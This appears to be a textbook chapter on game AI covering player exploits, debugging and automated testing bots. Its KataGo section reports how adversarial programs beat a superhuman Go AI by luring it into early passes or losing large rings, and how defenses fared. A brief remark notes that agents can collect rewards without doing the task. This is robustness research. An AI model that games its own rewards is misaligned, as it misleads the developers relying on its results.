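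Players call a win cheese when it comes from repeating a trick that exploits a weakness in a game or its AI. Skilled players exploit weaknesses too, but they have to adapt to what happens, while cheese works in much the same way every time. Exploiting a weakness that designers planted on purpose, such as slow reactions to attacks from behind, isn't cheese if they balanced the game around it. Cheese doesn't require a bug. The bottle trick, for example, exploits a noise rule that works as its author intended.

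### Routes, buckets and invisible lines

In *Pac-Man* (1980), four ghosts hunt the player through a maze, with periodic retreats as an intended weakness. Sturtevant reproduces their timetable in his lecture. On the first level, the ghosts retreat to their home corners for 7 seconds, chase for 20, and keep alternating until 84 seconds have passed, after which they chase for good. From the fifth level on, the third chase lasts 1,037 seconds, so the player gets very little rest.

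When the player frightens the ghosts, they wander at random for a few seconds, but the game restarts its random numbers from the same seed on every level. The same moves therefore always make the ghosts behave the same way, and players memorized routes that clear whole levels. Following a memorized route still takes skill, because the timing must be precise, but the player no longer has to decide anything. Working out a route is much closer to ordinary good play than copying one is.

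In *Skyrim*, a player can put a bucket over the head of a shopkeeper, who can't see through it, and then rob the shop. This is cheese without a bug, since every rule works as written. Objects block sight, players can move objects, and characters react to thefts they see, but no rule makes a shopkeeper react to a bucket on his head. Players love the trick as a joke. *Good AI is Predictable* (Steckly, 2016), a game developer's blog post, uses it to show when a trick stops being satisfying. Fooling a character makes players feel clever only if the character already seemed intelligent. If the trick is trivial, the character just looks stupid.

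Enemies that stop chasing at an invisible line are harder to classify. Designers often tie an enemy to an area so that it doesn't wander into another part of the game. A player who runs across the line to escape is using the rule as intended, but one who stands just beyond it, shoots, waits for the enemy to turn back and shoots again is using cheese. The enemy's code is the same in both cases, so whether something is cheese depends partly on how the player uses the rule.

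All these tricks depend on predictability, which also lets players learn and plan. Steckly argues that once players can predict a character, tricking it becomes another tool. He also points out that predictable enemies can still be hard to beat. The enemies in the *Mario* games are completely predictable, but players still have to time their jumps. Predictability makes a stealth guard lose more of his difficulty, because outwitting him is most of the challenge.

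### A guard and two doors

A small game shows how much a guard gains by being unpredictable. He can watch one of two doors, and an intruder tries one of them without knowing which. The rich door is worth 2 to the intruder and the poor door is worth 1, but a watched door yields nothing:

| | Intruder tries rich door | Intruder tries poor door |
|---|---|---|
| Guard watches rich door | 0 | 1 |
| Guard watches poor door | 2 | 0 |

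If the guard always watches the same door and the intruder knows it, the intruder takes the other one and gets at least 1. Now suppose the guard watches the rich door with probability p. On average, the intruder gets

2 × (1 − p) from the rich door, and 1 × p from the poor door.

The guard does best when these payoffs are equal, because otherwise the intruder would pick the better door. Setting 2 − 2p = p gives p = 2/3, so the guard should watch the rich door two thirds of the time. The intruder then averages 2/3 whichever door he tries.

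A designer may still reject this guard, because the calculation minimizes the intruder's average payoff, while the designer wants the player to have a good time and usually to win. The guard also makes planning pointless. Both doors are worth 2/3 on average, so a player who has studied the guard for an hour does no better than one who tosses a coin, and a player who gets caught learns nothing from it.

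Random guards can also make players overcautious. Steckly warns that when players can't predict a character's response, they have to treat it as a risk, and most then play slowly and carefully, which he considers boring. If the intruder loses 1 point when caught and the guard keeps the same odds, the rich door is worth 2 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 = 0 points on average, and the poor door 1 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. A sensible player therefore always chooses the poor door and never sees what is behind the rich one.

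Randomness can also create a different exploit. A player who saves the game outside the rich door and reloads after every failure will get in after three tries on average. The designer could store the random seed in the saved game, so that the guard makes the same choice after each reload. But then the player learns exactly where the guard will be from one failed attempt.

The designer can keep the variety and still reward planning by letting the player see the result. Suppose the guard picks a door at random each night. The player can't predict the choice before the level starts, but can easily discover it during the level by climbing onto a roof. A player who looks first takes the poor door two thirds of the time and gets 1, and takes the rich door one third of the time and gets 2. That averages 4/3, twice what a player gets without looking.

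### Remedies and their costs

Dill recommends some randomness for many games, so that players can't predict and exploit the characters, but every random choice has to look reasonable. A guard may search the stairs or the storeroom, but he shouldn't search a wall. Each extra option needs testing, and players need some sign of which one the guard has chosen. Randomness also doesn't fix a weakness that all the options share. If none of a guard's five search routes includes the roof, players will hide there.

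Developers can also write a counter to a particular trick. Steckly suggests that a guard shouldn't react the same way every time a player distracts him with a noise. For example, after the player throws a second bottle, the guard might stay where he is and call a colleague. He should probably also say that he isn't falling for it again, or players may think the game has stopped registering the noise. But the new rule is also predictable, so a player who wants a guard to stay put now only has to throw two bottles.

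Removing the reward for an exploit can work better than blocking it. Many online role-playing games restore an enemy's health when it gives up a chase and walks home, so players gain nothing by shooting it from beyond the point where it stops chasing. However, a player who flees a hard fight with no intention of exploiting the enemy also loses all their progress against it. Developers could instead have an enemy take cover when it can't reach its attacker, but this requires more code and animation.

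If players find a trick after release, the studio can patch the game. It then has to test the change for side effects, and players who built their plans around the old behavior have to learn the new one. Whether a patch is worthwhile depends on who the trick harms. In a single-player game, putting a bucket over a shopkeeper's head to rob him doesn't affect anyone else, and players can choose not to do it. In an online competition, a similar trick takes wins away from other people, and players who dislike it may feel forced to use it themselves.

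### Stronger opponents with blind spots

A strong learned opponent would be immune to cheese if cheese worked only against crude, hand-written rules. In April 2019, OpenAI Five, a team of five learned players for the online battle game *Dota 2*, beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4 percent, and 29 human teams won the other 42. So at least 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten it. A team might win repeatedly because it has found an exploit or because it's very good, and we can't tell which from the totals.

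Researchers have much better evidence about KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones by enclosing them. KataGo learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network to find out how it would play in any position.

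The attacker first learned to make KataGo end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules in use, KataGo got no points for territory that still had enemy stones in it. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, waited for KataGo to pass, and then passed too. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, meaning without looking ahead. Training the attacker to this level took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

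Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule by hand, as a game developer might, to stop KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the corrected program. So they trained a new attacker, which found a worse weakness. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, often until one move before it lost the ring.

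More search made KataGo harder to beat but did not stop the attack. Go researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before a move. At 4,096 visits, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97 percent of games against the original program. At ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games. Amateurs could easily beat the attacker because it was bad at Go.

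This attack is cheese in almost every respect, and people could copy it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start, according to the Chinese news report *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (观察者网, 2026).

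Opponents could exploit KataGo just by knowing that it would misjudge one kind of position, even though nobody could have predicted most of its moves. Making a character's behavior more complex may therefore make it harder for ordinary players to understand but no harder to exploit.

### Repairing KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 search visits a move. But after more training against the improved program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits a move.

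Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly. They trained new attackers against each finished program and let the program search 65,536 visits a move:

| Defense | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| More practice on hand-made ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attackers and defenders in turn | 42% |
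| A transformer, a different kind of neural network | 78% |

The transformer result matters because KataGo's usual network processes the board in small neighborhoods, which seemed a likely reason for it to miss a large ring. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is how these programs learn. A program that plays only against itself never meets an opponent that would exploit its blind spots.

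They also found an attack that didn't use rings, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for nothing. The attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but it was less effective when KataGo searched more.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Mixing the two kinds of network cut the ring attack's estimated chance of success from 70 to 24 percent. But they measured this on 24 games that Wang's team had supplied, and did not train a new attacker. Tseng and colleagues found that a fixed attack is comparatively easy to defend against, so this is a less demanding test.

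KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved because there are too many variations to cover with examples, while he says people can often grasp the idea after seeing a few. KataGo has since released a transformer network, and the analysis service AI Sensei reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. AI Sensei's announcement doesn't mention rings, and greater strength alone didn't protect earlier versions.

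Developers can look for such weaknesses before release. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for game situations a trained AI player handles badly, without training an attacker first. Fixing a weakness may still require retraining the character, whereas a developer whose hand-written guard ignores the roof can add the roof to the guard's search.

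The defenses did make new attacks require more computing. Against the program that had gone through nine rounds of training, a new attacker needed about 500 days on a single graphics processor to win 60 percent of games at only 256 visits. Few players would use that much computing to beat a video game, but only the first person to find a trick has to do the work. Pelrine learned the ring attack by reading game records, and other people have since used it to beat at least four other Go programs.

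## Debugging and testing character behavior

Go players could learn the ring attack from KataGo's lost games because every move was recorded. A developer who hears that a guard "gave up for no reason" has much less to work with, unless the game recorded what the guard was doing. Developers debug a character to find out why it did something, and test it to find things it could do that nobody has noticed yet.

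### Looking inside the guard

In his interview with Champandard and Kumar, Iassenev, who built the A-Life system for *S.T.A.L.K.E.R.*, advised developers to give every component of a character its own debugging display. He recommended drawing paths on the screen at every stage of their calculation. If a guard walks into a crate, the program may have planned a path through the crate, or it may have planned a good path and then cut a corner while smoothing that path. The guard looks the same either way, but the lines show which step went wrong. Iassenev also drew visibility checks to find out why a character hadn't seen something.

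Iassenev's team built a screen that gathered data from every layer of a character. For a guard, the screen might show what it has sensed, its current state, its destination and the animation playing. If the state is Chase but the guard is strolling, the decision was fine and something went wrong later. Iassenev also called pausing the game and changing its speed invaluable for debugging movement. A six-frame turn lasts a tenth of a second at normal speed, but a full second when slowed tenfold.

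Commercial engines now include similar displays. Epic Games' *Using the Gameplay Debugger in Unreal Engine* describes a live overlay that shows a character's behavior tree, blackboard, perception and nearby walkable ground. This is usually too much to read at once, so developers choose which categories to show. CryEngine's *AI Debug Viewer* can replay a character's movements from the character's point of view.

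In *Halo 2*, Isla explains, each character acts on its own record of where its targets are, which can differ from where they really are. This lets players trick enemies and also helps with debugging. If a guard searches the wrong crate because its record is out of date, the game is probably working as intended. If the record is right and the guard still searches the wrong crate, the fault is in its decision or its movement.

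A decision log shows how the program reached its choice. For most decisions, *Halo 2* went through a list of behaviors in order of priority. Programmers could insert code at any point in the list. This code was never chosen as a behavior, but it ran whenever the program reached it and could, for example, write a line in a log. Some of these insertions were hacks, Isla admits, so Bungie required each one to have a label and appear in a global list.

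Bungie also made most of the conditions in these lists yes-or-no tests. Isla thought it was almost impossible to get exact priorities among twenty or more behaviors by adjusting numerical scores. Yes-or-no tests are also easier to read in a log. A developer who sees "Player visible: no" knows why a guard didn't chase, but one who sees "chase 0.58, patrol 0.61" still has to work out where the numbers came from.

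### Recordings and exact replay

Live displays are little help with a bug that appeared once on someone else's computer. Epic Games' *Visual Logger in Unreal Engine* describes a tool that records snapshots of each character's data, along with text messages and drawn shapes such as paths. The developer can then drag a marker along a timeline to see the data at any moment. Epic gives the example of odd AI behavior caused by a variable that changes for a single frame, too briefly for anyone to notice by watching.

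Epic Games (2015) suggested that testers always record their sessions so they can attach the recording to any bug they report. In the talk *The Visual Logger*, Bastable, an engineer at the studio Rare, recommends using the tool for more than AI and describes how it helped the makers of the online pirate game *Sea of Thieves* find bugs across a network. Epic Games' *Animation Rewind Debugger in Unreal Engine* covers a related animation tool that also shows variables and the positions of state machines.

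A debugging recording contains only what developers set it up to capture. In the Visual Logger, a later snapshot of a character overwrites an earlier one from the same frame. In the Rewind Debugger, developers must turn on a feature before recording to see how each step of an animation affects a character's pose.

Exact replay, as in *Halo 3*, gets around this by running the game again. In symbols, one step of the game is

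sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ, rₜ, Δt),

where s is the complete state of the game, u is the player's input, r is the random numbers drawn during the step, and Δt is the step's length. If the starting state is the same and every u, r and Δt matches, every later state matches too. The function f must also stay the same, which means the same version of the program, the same arithmetic and the same order of updating the characters. In an online game, messages from other machines count as inputs.

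Replay files, which store the player's input, can be much smaller than recordings of what every character did. As an invented example, suppose a ten-minute session runs at 60 frames a second, the input takes 10 bytes a frame, and a useful snapshot takes 200 bytes per character per frame. With 50 characters, the inputs come to 360 kilobytes and the snapshots to 360 megabytes, a thousand times as much.

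Saving the random seed isn't always enough to reproduce a character's behavior. Suppose a guard and a flickering torch draw random numbers from the same sequence. If an artist adds a second torch, it uses up numbers the guard would have received, so the guard may turn left where it used to turn right, even though the replay starts from the same seed. Developers can avoid this by giving characters and scenery separate sequences.

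Exact replay lets a developer rerun a guard's chase of the player with log messages that nobody thought to add during the original session. But once the developer changes the guard's behavior, the player's recorded inputs may no longer make sense, because the player was dodging a guard who is now somewhere else. So replay is better for finding the cause of a bug than for proving that a fix works.

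### A guard who gives up too early

Here is how these tools might explain one mistake by the stealth guard, who should abandon a chase thirty seconds after losing sight of the player. A tester reports that he gave up after about eleven seconds, and attaches a recording:

| Time | What the tester saw | What the recording shows |
|---|---|---|
| 22.0 seconds | The guard starts to chase | State changes to Chase, with a clear line of sight |
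| 22.4 seconds | Nothing unusual | A pillar blocks the line of sight for one frame, and a 30-second countdown starts |
| 41.0 seconds | The player hides behind a crate | The line of sight is blocked, and the countdown stands at 11.4 seconds |
| 52.4 seconds | The guard gives up | The countdown reaches zero, and the state changes to Return |

The developer works backward from the moment the guard gave up. The log shows that he gave up because the countdown ran out, so the program didn't choose the wrong rule. The timeline shows that the countdown started at 22.4 seconds instead of 41.0. The line of sight drawn for that moment passes through a pillar, which blocked the guard's view of the player. He could see the player again one frame later, but no rule canceled the countdown.

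The fix is to store the time on every frame in which the guard sees the player, and end the chase thirty seconds after the last stored time. Without the recording, a developer might have raised the limit until this chase lasted long enough, which would have made every chase without a pillar too long. The recording also shows a worse case that the tester didn't encounter, in which the guard would have turned around at 52.4 seconds and walked away even if the player had stayed in full view.

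The developer can now add an automatic test with one guard, one pillar and one player. The test will catch this bug if it returns, but it won't show what happens if the player jumps into a river during the chase.

### Too many combinations to try

It took four rules together to kill the cats in *Dwarf Fortress*, but even pairs and groups of three are too numerous to test by hand. With 50 rules, the number of pairs is

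50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225,

and the number of groups of three is

50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600.

With 50 rules, if each combination takes five minutes to test, the pairs take about 102 hours and the triples about 1,633 hours, or 41 working weeks. One more rule adds 50 pairs and 1,225 triples. Any change to the game could also break combinations that worked before, and *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) notes that popular games sometimes go through more than three internal releases a day.

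These figures overstate the problem in one way, because ordinary play tests many combinations at once. A session that involves ten of the rules includes 45 pairs and 120 triples. If each session involved ten rules at random, about 490 sessions would cover 95 percent of the triples. But in practice, some rules come up constantly and others almost never. If three rules each come up independently in one session out of a hundred, all three come up together in one session out of a million. Thousands of bots can play far more sessions than a team of people, but somebody has to decide what the bots should try to do and how the program will detect when something has gone wrong.

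### Bots that follow scripts and bots that explore

The simplest testing bots follow a script, such as walking from the start of a level to the end. Like authored characters, they appeal to developers because they are predictable and repeat their behavior exactly. But scripted bots usually find their way with a navigation mesh, a map of the ground where characters should be able to walk, so they rarely go where players aren't supposed to go, which is where many bugs are.

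In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at EA compared a scripted bot with a learning agent on a small course with a wall that looked solid but that characters could walk through. The scripted bot took the official route around the wall, while the learning agent, rewarded for getting closer to its goal, learned to walk straight through it. On another course, learning agents got stuck in all five traps the researchers had set. The system performed about 30,000 actions a second, which the researchers equated to 3,000 human players.

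Agents that only pursue a goal may ignore the rest of the level. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) designed *Wuji*, an earlier testing system, to balance winning with exploring, because some bugs appear only after a player has completed difficult tasks. They first analyzed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games and derived four oracles, which are rules for recognizing a failure. They then combined reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method and found three previously unknown bugs in commercial games, which the games' developers confirmed.

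EA next tried rewarding exploration alone. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, released 320 agents onto a test map 500 meters on each side, with jumps, climbable walls and elevators. The program treated places within about 5 meters of each other as the same place, and gave a reward of

R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500),

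where N is the number of visits to that place so far. A place with 250 visits was worth 0.25, and one with 500 was worth nothing, so the agents had a reason to move on. They often restarted from places that few agents had reached.

The agents covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours, while agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas. They found the bugs the researchers had planted and several others. At one corner, the slope of the walls let them climb to a platform without taking the elevator. In another place, they got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. To find places where players might get stuck, the researchers looked for spots where unusually many one-minute runs ended.

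Later work extended the idea to teams. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a 2025 system in which two cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game's levels than one agent did.

### Bots that play like people

Bots built to explore are a poor way to measure difficulty, because a puzzle they can't solve may be easy for people. A bot that imitates human players is more useful for this. Gudmundsson and colleagues at King, the studio behind *Candy Crush*, took this approach in 2018. According to Bergdahl and colleagues, King's program learned from records of human play to predict the moves people would make, then played puzzle levels to test how playable they were.

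If such a bot wins 30 percent of the time, 1,000 attempts are enough to estimate that rate to within about 3 percentage points. But if people would win 45 percent of the time, more attempts by the bot won't correct the 15-point error. The studio has to check the bot against real players, and again when it adds a new kind of puzzle.

King's later bots are also designed to play like people rather than outperform them, according to the trade site WN Hub. Designers still decide what experience a level should provide, but when a level misses it, a bot can adjust the level according to set criteria, and designers then review the best versions.

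EA's researchers proposed a different measure of difficulty, which is how much practice an agent needs. Their agents took 88 million frames to reach 80 percent of the best score on a simple course, 299 million on one with climbing, and 342 million when some of its platforms moved. This order is plausible, but the researchers didn't check it against how hard people found the courses.

### Why surprises are welcome in testing

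Learning agents have no built-in information about how a game is meant to work. Bergdahl and colleagues argue that this is useful in testing, though it might be a disadvantage elsewhere. A guard that walks through a wall in a released game makes the game look broken to players, but a test agent that does the same exposes a bug for the developers. They don't need to know why the agent took that route, because the recording shows them the hole in the wall. Studios can therefore accept learning agents much more easily as testers than as characters.

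EA used this kind of agent against the goalkeeper in its ice hockey game *NHL 26*. Human testers already looked for exploits, ways of shooting that beat the goalkeeper too easily, but they had to repeat the work after every change. An ordinary learning agent was little help because, across 20 separate training runs, it found only two ways to score, one in 9 runs and the other in 11.

*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues, 2026) solved this by training agents one after another and giving no reward for what earlier agents had found. A new agent earned nothing for scoring from within 2 meters of an earlier agent's usual spot with the same type of shot. The agents could act only once every five frames, so that people could copy what they did. One set of ten agents took 14 hours to train on a single computer. When the researchers first showed their results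 to the development team, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in the same earlier version of the game.

Some agents even scored without shooting. The researchers hadn't expected this, and their program at first missed those strategies because it stored only shots. They conclude that exploits are hard to define before anyone has seen them.

The method can't tell an exploit from a good shot that the designers want players to make, so a person has to review every result. It also can't confirm a repair. Suppose a search finds an existing exploit 70 percent of the time, and a programmer's fix has an even chance of having worked. If the next search doesn't find the exploit, the chance that it is still there is

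0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) ≈ 23%.

Rerunning the old agent doesn't help much either, because it has learned the exact behavior of the old goalkeeper. A slight change to the goalkeeper can make the agent fail without removing the exploit. Fuchs and colleagues therefore still have human testers imitate the exploit after each fix.

### Language models as testers

Learning agents need training for each game, and often retraining when the game changes, while a language model can start from a written instruction. In *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest*, Tang (2025) applied a language model to an open-source game similar to *Candy Crush* by turning pictures of the board into tables of numbers and asking the model for moves.

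Wang and colleagues tested a more ambitious system, TITAN, on two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN simplifies the game's state, for instance by describing health as high, medium or low, and gives the model a few recommended actions. After 20 actions without progress, it prompts the model to reconsider its approach and report whether it has found a bug.

TITAN completed 95 percent of 20 tasks, compared with 82 percent for a version of Wuji and 100 percent for professional human testers. In the first game, TITAN found 9 known bugs, Wuji found 5, and the human testers found 2. The comparison is slightly unfair to the human testers, who were new to both games and mostly concentrated on finishing the tasks. But by exploring, TITAN also found four bugs that the developers hadn't known about, including a quest that required six kills but sometimes ended after five. Its false-alarm rate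 was 30 percent, and eight game-testing operations adopted it.

*GBQA* (Jiang, Chen and Chen, 2026), a benchmark published in April 2026, gave language models 30 small games with 124 bugs that human experts had confirmed. The best model at the time found 48 percent of the bugs when it could read the design documents and source code, and 35 percent when it could only play. Of the easy bugs that models found, most turned up within 300 steps. Models were still finding hard bugs, which required them to remember something from much earlier, when the researchers stopped them at 500 steps. The list of bugs began with reports from another AI tester, so it may leave out bugs that are especially hard for AI to notice.

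By November 2026, language-model testers had become more practical. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe Buddy, a tester built at Riot Games from ready-made models and tools. They tried it on an unpublished role-playing game, so the models couldn't have read a guide to it. Told only to "win the game", Buddy could finish the main story in about 45 minutes or more, at a median cost of 69 cents with one of the cheaper models.

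The researchers then planted 48 bugs in the game's quests. Buddy reported what it expected, what happened instead and whether it could continue, and another language model checked the reports against the code. Two of the models running Buddy, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, each found 31 of the bugs, or 65 percent. With Astra, Buddy also found 11 bugs that nobody had planted, and only one of its 67 reports remained unconfirmed. These results aren't directly comparable with GBQA's, because the games and bugs were different.

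Buddy can also turn a successful run into a script for testing later versions of the game. Early scripts failed for much the same reason that recorded inputs do. They sent the player to where a character had stood during the first run, even though the character had since moved, or looked for an item in a particular inventory slot. The improved scripts check the game's current state before each action and choose a method that fits. One completed the whole game in 7.6 minutes without using a language model. Once the flexible agent had found a way through the game, the studio had a cheap, predictable test that it could run on every new version.

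### What the bots don't notice

Older testing bots could recognize a crash or a character stuck in a hole, but they could not judge whether a scene made sense. Language models can make some of these judgments. Buddy's planted bugs included misleading directions, quest descriptions that gave away a twist, and a necessary item that dropped 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. A player would need an average of 200 attempts to get it, instead of two. A simple bot might keep trying without reporting a problem.

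Buddy still skips much of what a person experiences. It mostly reads the game's data and uses commands such as "talk to this character", so it can miss a button that doesn't work or text that nobody can read. In the runs that tested whether it could finish the game, the player character was invincible and won every fight instantly. Developers can tell Buddy to play as a hero or a diplomat, which sends it along different routes, but Maniar and Banatt don't claim it behaves like real players. They hope it will leave human testers more time for matters of taste.

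Testing a character includes checking how it comes across to players. *Halo*'s testers thought a pause was a bug, though Bungie had put it there deliberately. According to *They're Random, Baby!*, playtests also showed that distance changed how clever the enemies seemed. Enemies looked oblivious to danger when players sniped at them from far away, and robotic and awkward at very close range. Bungie adjusted the range of the game's weapons and the distance at which enemies became active to keep players where the AI looked best.

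People can also get bored or fed up. In an early *Halo* playtest, more than half of the participants asked to stop playing and go home. Much of Bungie's early design work aimed to make people want to stay.

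## Why researchers and studios want different agents

Researchers usually succeed by showing that a new method works, or that it beats older methods on a test other people can repeat. A studio's success depends on releasing a game that people enjoy, on schedule and on hardware that players already own. If enemies fight well but make playtesters want to stop playing, the studio has a problem, even though a research team with the same enemies might have a result worth publishing.

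*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* finds that shared benchmarks are stronger for playing games with clear limits than for measuring players' experience. Researchers who want comparable results therefore have a reason to work on agents that win, even if few studios need a character that always wins.

### From beating champions to entertaining players

Sony's racing agent GT Sophy learned to drive in the *Gran Turismo* games through reinforcement learning. It beat some of the world's best players and appeared on the cover of *Nature* in 2022. The team then had to turn it into an opponent for everyone who owned *Gran Turismo 7*. In Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* (2024), researcher Patrick MacAlpine called this "in many ways more challenging" than beating the best players.

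In GTPlanet's *What's Next for Gran Turismo Sophy?* (2023), Peter Wurman of Sony AI said Sophy drove so well that the team struggled to find combinations of cars that made races fun for players of different abilities. The team later brought Sophy's driving closer to that of average players. According to GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next*, the released version sometimes loses control in a turn or runs off the track, which makes it feel more like another person.

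Sophy also had to do far more in the game than in the research. It could drive four cars in February 2023 and more than 300 by November, on any of nine kinds of tire, which makes over 2,700 combinations of car and tire on each track. Checking these by hand could have taken hundreds of hours, so the team ran automatic tests on more than 1,000 PlayStations at once. They left out some cars that Sophy still couldn't drive reliably.

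During testing, Sophy sometimes spun out when it saw four or more cars ahead, because this had rarely happened in training. With the deadline close, the team got the game ready for release by limiting the number of cars Sophy took into account, rather than teaching it to handle crowded races.

EA's learned goalkeeper saved more shots than the hand-written one but passed fewer of the designers' tests. Sestini and colleagues think those tests favor the old goalkeeper and the training situations favor the new one, so they put most weight on a separate set of 2,000 shots. The new goalkeeper saved 73 percent of these and the old one 66 percent. This compares saves fairly, but a designer may still care more about one badly handled corner kick than about the save rate.

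### Seventeen interviews in 2020

Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, asked 17 people who created game characters about the difficulties they had faced. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six at industrial research labs. The researchers found them by snowball sampling, in which participants help find others. They transcribed more than 21 hours of interviews, labeled the passages that described difficulties, and grouped the labels into themes until further analysis added nothing new.

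The lab employees used machine learning, while the studio developers mostly used hand-written methods. The labs also expected their staff to produce demonstrations, not finished products. The study is therefore better evidence of what went wrong when people tried reinforcement learning than of why most studios didn't try it.

All the reinforcement learning engineers found training too slow. One said that his agent could collect only five samples of experience a second and needed a couple of million to learn anything meaningful, which he estimated would take a couple of weeks. Commercial games were hard to speed up because their physics went wrong at higher speeds. Bugs in unfinished versions, such as attacks that didn't work, could also block training altogether.

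After training, developers still had to find out what the agent had learned. Three participants said graphs of its progress were a poor guide to its behavior. A suspiciously high score could mean the agent had found a way to collect rewards without doing the task. One designer had to set a goal, train the agent, watch it play and adjust the settings, and each round took days.

Finished characters also had to run fast enough, which is why one studio engineer chose utility scoring over neural networks. Another engineer's code had to choose actions for 24 opponents in 3 milliseconds on seven-year-old hardware, or 125 microseconds for each.

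Hand-written characters didn't give designers all the control they wanted either. A designer at a large studio could reorder the blocks in a behavior tree but needed an engineer to change most of what the blocks did. At another studio, a huge monster stood around looking stupid because it couldn't reach the player on a map built for small creatures, where the team had put it. An engineer said the many numbers in a utility system had "a very high barrier to entry".

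### What has changed since

Recent evidence comes mostly from individual projects, so it shows what some teams can now do but not what most developers think. Sestini and colleagues, who cite the 2020 interviews, list seven requirements that they say academic work overlooks. An agent should train quickly, follow the designer's wishes, fit into existing systems and be maintainable. It also needs to be easy to test and fix, behave authentically, and run within the game's time budget. Their own results answer some of the earlier complaints:

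| | Interviews in 2020 | EA's projects in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting experience | 5 samples a second in one project | 120 a second, using five copies of the football game |
| Training | Days or weeks | About 12 hours for the goalkeeper, 2 hours for a soldier's movement |
| Making a correction | Days for each round of changes | 2 to 4 hours for a specific fault |
| Running in the game | 125 microseconds per opponent in one studio's budget | 170 microseconds for the goalkeeper, within a budget of 200 |
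| Designer's control | Seven participants stressed its importance | No known tool for shaping the style of a character in a commercial game |
| Understanding behavior | Training graphs were a poor guide | Networks are still hard to interpret |

Collecting about 6 million training samples takes two weeks at five samples a second, but only 14 hours at 120. The faster rate makes ordinary trial and adjustment possible, because a developer can start a run in the evening and look at the result the next day. The last two rows have changed much less. Sony's agent with adjustable fighting styles comes close to the missing tool.

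Embark Studios also released a game with learned behavior, the shooter *ARC Raiders*, whose large robots learned to walk. In 80 Level's *Inside the Magic of Machine Learning That Powers Enemy AI*, research lead Martin Singh-Blom said the studio found no other method that worked for legged robots in a physics-based world. Behavior trees still decide where the robots go. The robots don't learn during play, though players suspect the robots are learning from them. When the developers see behavior they like, perhaps in a player's video, they build training situations that encourage it.

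*Combining Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees for NPCs in Video Games* describes commercial adoption of reinforcement learning as slow. It says that researchers have often suggested combining learning with behavior trees, but that developers rarely combine the two.

Research on characters driven by language models has some of the same gaps. Of the 42 papers that *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* reviewed, 32 treated response speed as a concern, but only seven measured it. Five offered designers an authoring tool, and none calculated what the characters would cost to run.

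Recent interviews with developers have mostly been about using AI to make content. *Generative AI in Game Development* (2025), which combines several such studies, reports that some participants felt less authorship over games they had made with AI. Three Austrian experts found AI output useful for early ideas but said it needed extensive refinement before production. These findings are about a different use of AI, but they suggest that creative control still matters when the tools are fast.

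### Measuring what an author gets for the effort

Researchers have also tried to measure this control. Chen, Nelson and Mateas (2009), in *Evaluating the Authorial Leverage of Drama Management*, define authorial leverage as the power a tool gives an author to create a good experience that meets the author's goals, relative to how complex the tool is to write for.

Researchers studied a drama manager, a program that tracks a game's story and intervenes to improve it. The game's author lists the important events, the interventions the manager may make, and what makes a sequence of events good. For example, the manager can have a character walk up and hand the player a sword. The game's author rates this 0.9 out of 1 for manipulativeness, because it may make players feel pushed around. After each event, the manager searches through possible continuations and picks the intervention, if any, that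 should lead to the best story.

An author could write the same behavior as ordinary scripts, each with its own trigger. To estimate how many, Chen and colleagues recorded the manager's decisions in 2,500 simulated playthroughs of a small adventure game and fitted decision trees to them. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions that ends in an action, much like a trigger and its script. They then applied three criteria:

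1. **How complex is the equivalent script?** A tree with 17 nodes did only slightly better than no manager at all. The closest match had 70, for a game with at most ten important events.
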